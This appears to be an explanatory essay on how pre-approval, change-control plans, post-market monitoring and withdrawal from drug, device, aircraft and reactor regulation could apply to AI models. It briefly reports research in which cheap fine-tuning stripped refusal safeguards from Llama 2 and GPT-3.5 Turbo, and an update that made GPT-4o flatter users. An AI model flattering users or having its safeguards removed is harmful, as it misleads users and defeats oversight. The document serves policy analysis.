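Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals if the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate test set. The company could not use the plan to release an update that found 94%, or to start selling the software for detecting tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

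The law also limits how far small changes can build up under such plans. A company that wants to show that a new device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later version updated under the plan.

The FDA had authorised about 500 AI-enabled devices before Congress created these plans, and only a small minority of the more than 1,000 devices now on its list have one, so there is little evidence yet about how well the plans prevent harmful updates.

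Other regulators have adopted or proposed similar arrangements. Drug companies can get advance approval for the tests they will use to check a manufacturing change, and the change may then need less review. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting reactor owners change their safety calculation methods without prior approval if they follow an approved programme for checking computer models (NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*). The agency would still have to approve the programme separately for each method, because it thinks a single process would not suit such different reactors and calculations.

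The FDA's plans do not cover general-purpose models, which are not medical devices unless a company sells them for a medical purpose. A company that builds a device on someone else's model could have a plan, but would need to stop that model from changing without the company's knowledge.

A similar plan for a general-purpose model would need a limit other than intended use. It could allow an update only if the new version scored no higher than the approved one on tests of hacking and biological weapons capability, and refused dangerous requests at least as often. That would cover routine updates, but a substantially more capable model would usually exceed these limits and need a new review.

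Such a plan would depend on the quality of its tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage bad decisions. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, although some of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly wrong. OpenAI began reversing it three days after completing the release.

### Review times and the pace of AI releases

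Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about 0.6 a month. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks. The monthly rate gives a rough estimate of how many times the lead would change during a review of a given length.

| Review | Length | Changes in the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review of AI models | Up to 30 days | 0.6 |
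| Standard FDA drug review | 10 months | 6 |
| NRC reactor review | 18 months | 11 |

A model that entered a ten-month review on the day it took the lead would probably be several models behind when the review ended. Even a 30-day wait would use up about 60% of a typical seven-week lead if rivals did not have to wait too.

These figures exaggerate the commercial harm in one respect, because a model can keep selling long after a competitor overtakes it. But the count leaves out the many smaller updates that don't produce a new leading model. If each of those needed a full review, the regulator would receive far more applications than the table suggests.

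### Monitoring and unfinished studies

Drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. Doctors and patients can also report problems, but most never do. The system is best at finding rare injuries that a doctor would immediately connect with a drug.

Common illnesses are harder to trace to a drug. Suppose 1% of a million older patients would have a heart attack each year without a new drug, and the drug raises the rate to 1.5%. The drug causes 5,000 heart attacks a year, but they look the same as the other 10,000. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke in long-term users.

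Regulators therefore often require further studies after approval, but companies are slow to finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg (2014) of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments, or 31%, and submitted eight more for FDA review. Some of the remaining 51 may not yet have been due. Still, a company has less reason to hurry once its product is on sale, especially if the study might show that the product doesn't work.

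Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies still have an incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator after a drug is approved, because they earn more from new products than from old ones and will have to apply again. The incentive could be stronger in AI, where new models come out more often. A law could bar a developer from applying for approval of its next model until it had finished the studies it promised for the last one.

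AI developers can monitor the use of hosted models, which run on the developers' own computers, and California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But if a model made online fraud slightly more common, the increase would be as hard to detect as a rise in heart attacks caused by a drug.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas if thousands of companies modify an AI model, an incident involving one version may reveal little about the others. Regulators would need to know which version was involved and how it differed from the one they had tested.

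### Grounding aircraft, recalling drugs and switching off models

The FAA can often order a repair instead of withdrawing an aircraft. It does this by issuing an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the affected aircraft unless the owner carries out a specified inspection or repair. Federal rules in the eCFR require the manufacturer to give every operator the details of an approved fix.

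A directive can also ground a whole fleet. In January 2013, after batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s without killing anyone, the FAA stopped US airlines from flying the type, and regulators abroad did the same. Only 50 were in service worldwide. They began returning to service in April, after Boeing redesigned the battery system. The grounding was easy to enforce because every airliner has a registered owner and is hard to hide.

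Withdrawing a drug can take much longer. The FDA cannot order a recall of most drugs, although companies usually agree to one when asked. It normally has to offer a hearing before it revokes an approval against a company's wishes. In 2011 the agency gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature births. The follow-up trial, reported in 2019, found no benefit, but the drug kept its approval until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately in an emergency, as one did in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin.

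A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than any airline can ground its fleet, as Anthropic demonstrated in June 2026. The developer can also move customers back to the previous version. A regulator could make withdrawal less disruptive by requiring developers to keep the last approved version ready to run.

However, switching off a model cannot undo what it has already done. A user may have saved instructions for a weapon, or an agent may have planted malicious software on someone else's computer.

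### Released weights and fine-tuning

A government could stop casual downloads of a model by ordering websites to remove its published weights, but anyone who already had a copy would need only suitable computers to keep running it. Aircraft owners, by contrast, need the manufacturer's parts and a valid certificate to keep flying.

People can also change a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A hospital might do this so that the model handles medical records better, while others do it to remove safeguards. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests.

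A developer has more control when customers fine-tune a model it hosts, because it can check the training examples and test the result. That control is still imperfect. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Rules based on computing power would miss changes this cheap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A $200 fine-tuning run uses far less than that. A regulator could instead define a substantial modification by its effect on the model's dangerous abilities or safeguards, although it would rarely find out about changes made in private.

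Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question whether developers could make models harder to modify for harmful purposes. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) have since made some progress. They removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of a fairly small model, and extensive later training on such material did not fully restore the missing knowledge. However, the model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a request. Removing the knowledge a frontier model needs for hacking would also sacrifice more useful ability, because much of the same knowledge helps programmers.

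A regulator reviewing a model before its weights were published would therefore need to test a version fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, since someone would probably make one soon after release. If that version were too dangerous, adding safeguards to the original would not help, so the regulator would have to refuse permission to publish the weights. It could still let the developer offer a hosted version.

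For people who fear political control of AI, it is also an advantage that published models cannot be recalled. An official can pressure a company to switch off a hosted model, but cannot take a published one away from everyone who has downloaded it. Requiring approval before publication would weaken that protection for new models, so it would be most intrusive where later withdrawal is least effective.
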